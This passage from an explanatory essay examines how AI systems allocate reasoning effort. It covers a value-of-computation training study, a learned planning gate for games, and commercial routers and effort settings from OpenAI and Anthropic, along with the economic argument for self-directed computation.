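Suppose 100 tokens of reasoning raise that probability from 0.2 to 0.8. The benefit is ln 4, or 1.39, and the penalty is 0.46, so the score is 0.93. On an easier question, reasoning raises the probability only from 0.90 to 0.95, a benefit of 0.05. With that benefit, a 10-token chain scores higher (−0.18) than a 100-token chain (−0.41).

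The researchers had each model write four chains per question, discarded those that led to wrong answers, and trained the model on the highest-scoring chain that remained. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The table compares the method with STaR, which trains in a similar way but selects chains only for correctness.

| Model | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy, STaR | Accuracy, value of computation | Tokens, STaR | Tokens, value of computation |
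|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 50.7% | 63.2% | 64.7% | 156.9 | 123.1 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.5% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 119.7 | 95.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.7% | 60.1% | 60.5% | 157.4 | 114.4 |

The models wrote 20 to 27 percent fewer tokens than with STaR, and accuracy hardly changed. They wrote 36 to 37 percent fewer than the untrained model did when shown worked examples.

It is less clear that the method taught the models to judge difficulty. De Sabbata and colleagues split the test questions into 4,412 easy ones and 2,700 hard ones, according to whether Phi-2 could answer them without reasoning. The models wrote less on the easy questions under every method, including those that did not take the amount of computation into account. The researchers had chosen worked examples whose length matched their difficulty, and expected these examples to influence the result. Some of the saving therefore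 came from the models writing less in general.

The score also requires the correct answer, which is available only in training. The finished model therefore cannot calculate the value of its own reasoning on a user's question and has to rely on what it learned. Thirty-three years after *Do the Right Thing*, Russell and Wefald's formula was used to design the controller, not to run it. The experiment used small models and short answers, and it is dated by the standards of current products.

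### A learned gate for game programs

More recent evidence about learned control comes from games. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that must plan while the game or their clock keeps running. Each program has a planner like AlphaZero's and a small network, called a gate, that chooses how long to plan before the next decision. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, the gate chooses one to four frames, and the program plays quick, unplanned moves while it waits. In timed versions of Hex and Go, planning uses up the player's clock while the board stays still.

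The table shows the average game score for the first three games. For Hex and Go it shows the average result of matches, where 1 is a win.

| Game | Best fixed amount of planning | Learned gate |
|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | 2,149 | 2,370 |
| Tetris | 27.6 | 45.6 |
| Snake | 14.91 | 16.54 |
| Speed Hex | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| Speed Go | 0.51 | 0.59 |

The gain was about 10 percent in Pac-Man and Snake and 65 percent in Tetris. The best fixed amount of planning in Tetris was three frames, a compromise the gate never chose. It moved at once on nearly empty boards and planned for two or four frames on crowded ones. In Hex and Go, the gate also beat hand-designed schedules that concentrate planning in the middle of the game, like those in earlier Go programs.

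The gate runs once per decision and takes a tiny fraction of the time of a search. It also learned from the games how harmful delay was, so the designers did not have to set a penalty by hand, as Graves did for adaptive computation time. Muppidi and colleagues still had to choose the available planning times for each game, and in the moving games the planner needed a perfect simulator of the rules. They tested no language models, but their results support the claim that choosing computation per problem beats a tuned fixed amount, as long as choosing it takes almost no computation.

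### Routers, effort settings and what companies sell

Companies began selling this kind of control to the public in 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chooses between them for each query. The router bases its choice on the type and complexity of the conversation, the need for tools, and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI trained it continuously on signals such as when users switched models by hand and which answers they preferred. Like SATzilla, the router picks a method for each problem before the main work begins.

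OpenAI planned from the start to merge the two models. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) described a fast model that could decide when to reason before responding, although a router still chose between the models. *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) attributes further savings to an overhaul of how the company trained the model to think. When asked to show one simple command, GPT‑5.1 used about 50 tokens and 2 seconds, compared with about 250 tokens and 10 seconds for GPT‑5. At the assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a million such requests a day would cost $2,000 less.

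According to Aigazine's report on an OpenAI chart, GPT-5.1 used 57 percent fewer tokens than GPT-5 on prompts at the 10th percentile of difficulty, about the same number at the median, and 71 percent more at the 90th percentile. The ratio of tokens used on hard prompts to tokens used on easy ones therefore became about four times as large.

Anthropic went further in letting the model decide. *Steering thinking*, part of its current documentation, explains that Claude models judge on each request whether to reason and how much, and that developers no longer set a budget of reasoning tokens. Developers can set an effort level, which is loose guidance, and a hard cap on total output length. At low effort Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks, and at the highest level it always reasons.

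The documentation also shows why control inside the model can take less computation than control from outside. Anthropic's servers store the processed start of a conversation to avoid processing it again, but they can't reuse it after the effort level changes. In the company's example, switching from high to medium effort made the servers reprocess 3,546 tokens. A model that varies its own reasoning under a fixed setting avoids this reprocessing.

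People still make part of the decision. OpenAI's *A model guide for the GPT‑6 family* (2026) advises developers on choosing a model and tuning its reasoning effort. OpenAI lists up to seven effort levels, from none to max, and recommends the higher ones only when tests show a benefit that justifies the delay and expense. The developer knows the cost of delay better than the model does, and the effort level is a rough substitute for that term in Horvitz's formula.

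Automatic model choice has nevertheless spread to products that act for their users. Sood (2026), in *ChatGPT Dots are getting smarter*, reports that OpenAI's Dots, assistants within ChatGPT, will pick a model for each task and can combine several on one job.

Competition has also pushed against self-directing computation. In December 2025, OpenAI ended automatic switching to a reasoning model for free users and subscribers to its cheaper Go plan, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. Those users now had to ask for reasoning themselves. *OpenAI Rolls Back Model Router for Free ChatGPT Users* (2025) adds that the router, which did the switching, had raised free users' use of reasoning models from under 1 percent to 7 percent, but had hurt the number of daily users because people preferred quick answers. If a reasoned answer costs 20 times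 as much as a fast one, the increase in reasoning would nearly double the average cost of a free query. Plus and Pro customers kept the router.

The company kept the router for customers who paid more and removed it for those who paid little or nothing. The router may have estimated difficulty well and still made poor choices for the lower-paying group, because it did not account for how much they disliked waiting or how little revenue they brought in.

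### Effort that reaches beyond computation

Coding agents blur Karnofsky's line between calculating and acting. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that the effort setting in its programming assistant controls how much Claude does as well as how long it reasons. At higher effort, Claude reads more files, runs more tests and gets further through a task before checking in with the user, while at lower effort it tends to ask the user for more context.

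One setting therefore controls both how much the model computes and how much it does without supervision. Reading a file gathers information, as a search step does, but it is also an action on someone's computer. Bostrom's worry applies only to systems that can take such actions, and Protos and the Othello programs could not.

A developer can still let a model decide how long to reason without letting it act freely, by giving it no tools or requiring a person to approve every command. Coding agents combine self-directed reasoning with freedom to act because the combination is useful, and each product's designers decide how much freedom to allow.

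### What the earlier rarity can and cannot show

Explicit controllers were rare before language models, which is strong evidence against one version of the economic argument, in which competition leads any program that would benefit from better control to reason explicitly about its computation. Developers in several competitive fields chose simpler rules, and the simplest adequate rule was enough to compete.

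The scarcity of explicit metareasoning is much weaker evidence of how strong the pressure would be in other conditions. Gwern allows that regulation, fear of disasters and unusual circumstances may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but maintains that "the pressure will always be there". Obstacles that outweighed the pressure could then explain any lack of adoption, so the record could hardly refute the claim unless someone also measured the obstacles. One obstacle is easy to measure. In much everyday software, each query uses so little computation that better control could save almost none, which is enough to explain why developers there did without it.

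The evidence is also incomplete, even for recent products. When GPT-5 appeared, Fortune (2025) reported that outsiders could not tell whether GPT-4 had also used a router.

Language models are the best support for the conditional form of the argument, in which the advantage of self-directing computation grows with the cost and value of each task. Once a single answer could cost several cents, companies soon adopted learned control and advertised it. But reinforcement learning had also made control a by-product of training that the companies were already doing, with almost no overhead when the model runs. Because the two changes arrived together, we cannot tell from the products of 2025 and 2026 how much of the shift came from stronger economic pressure and how much from learned control becoming cheaper.
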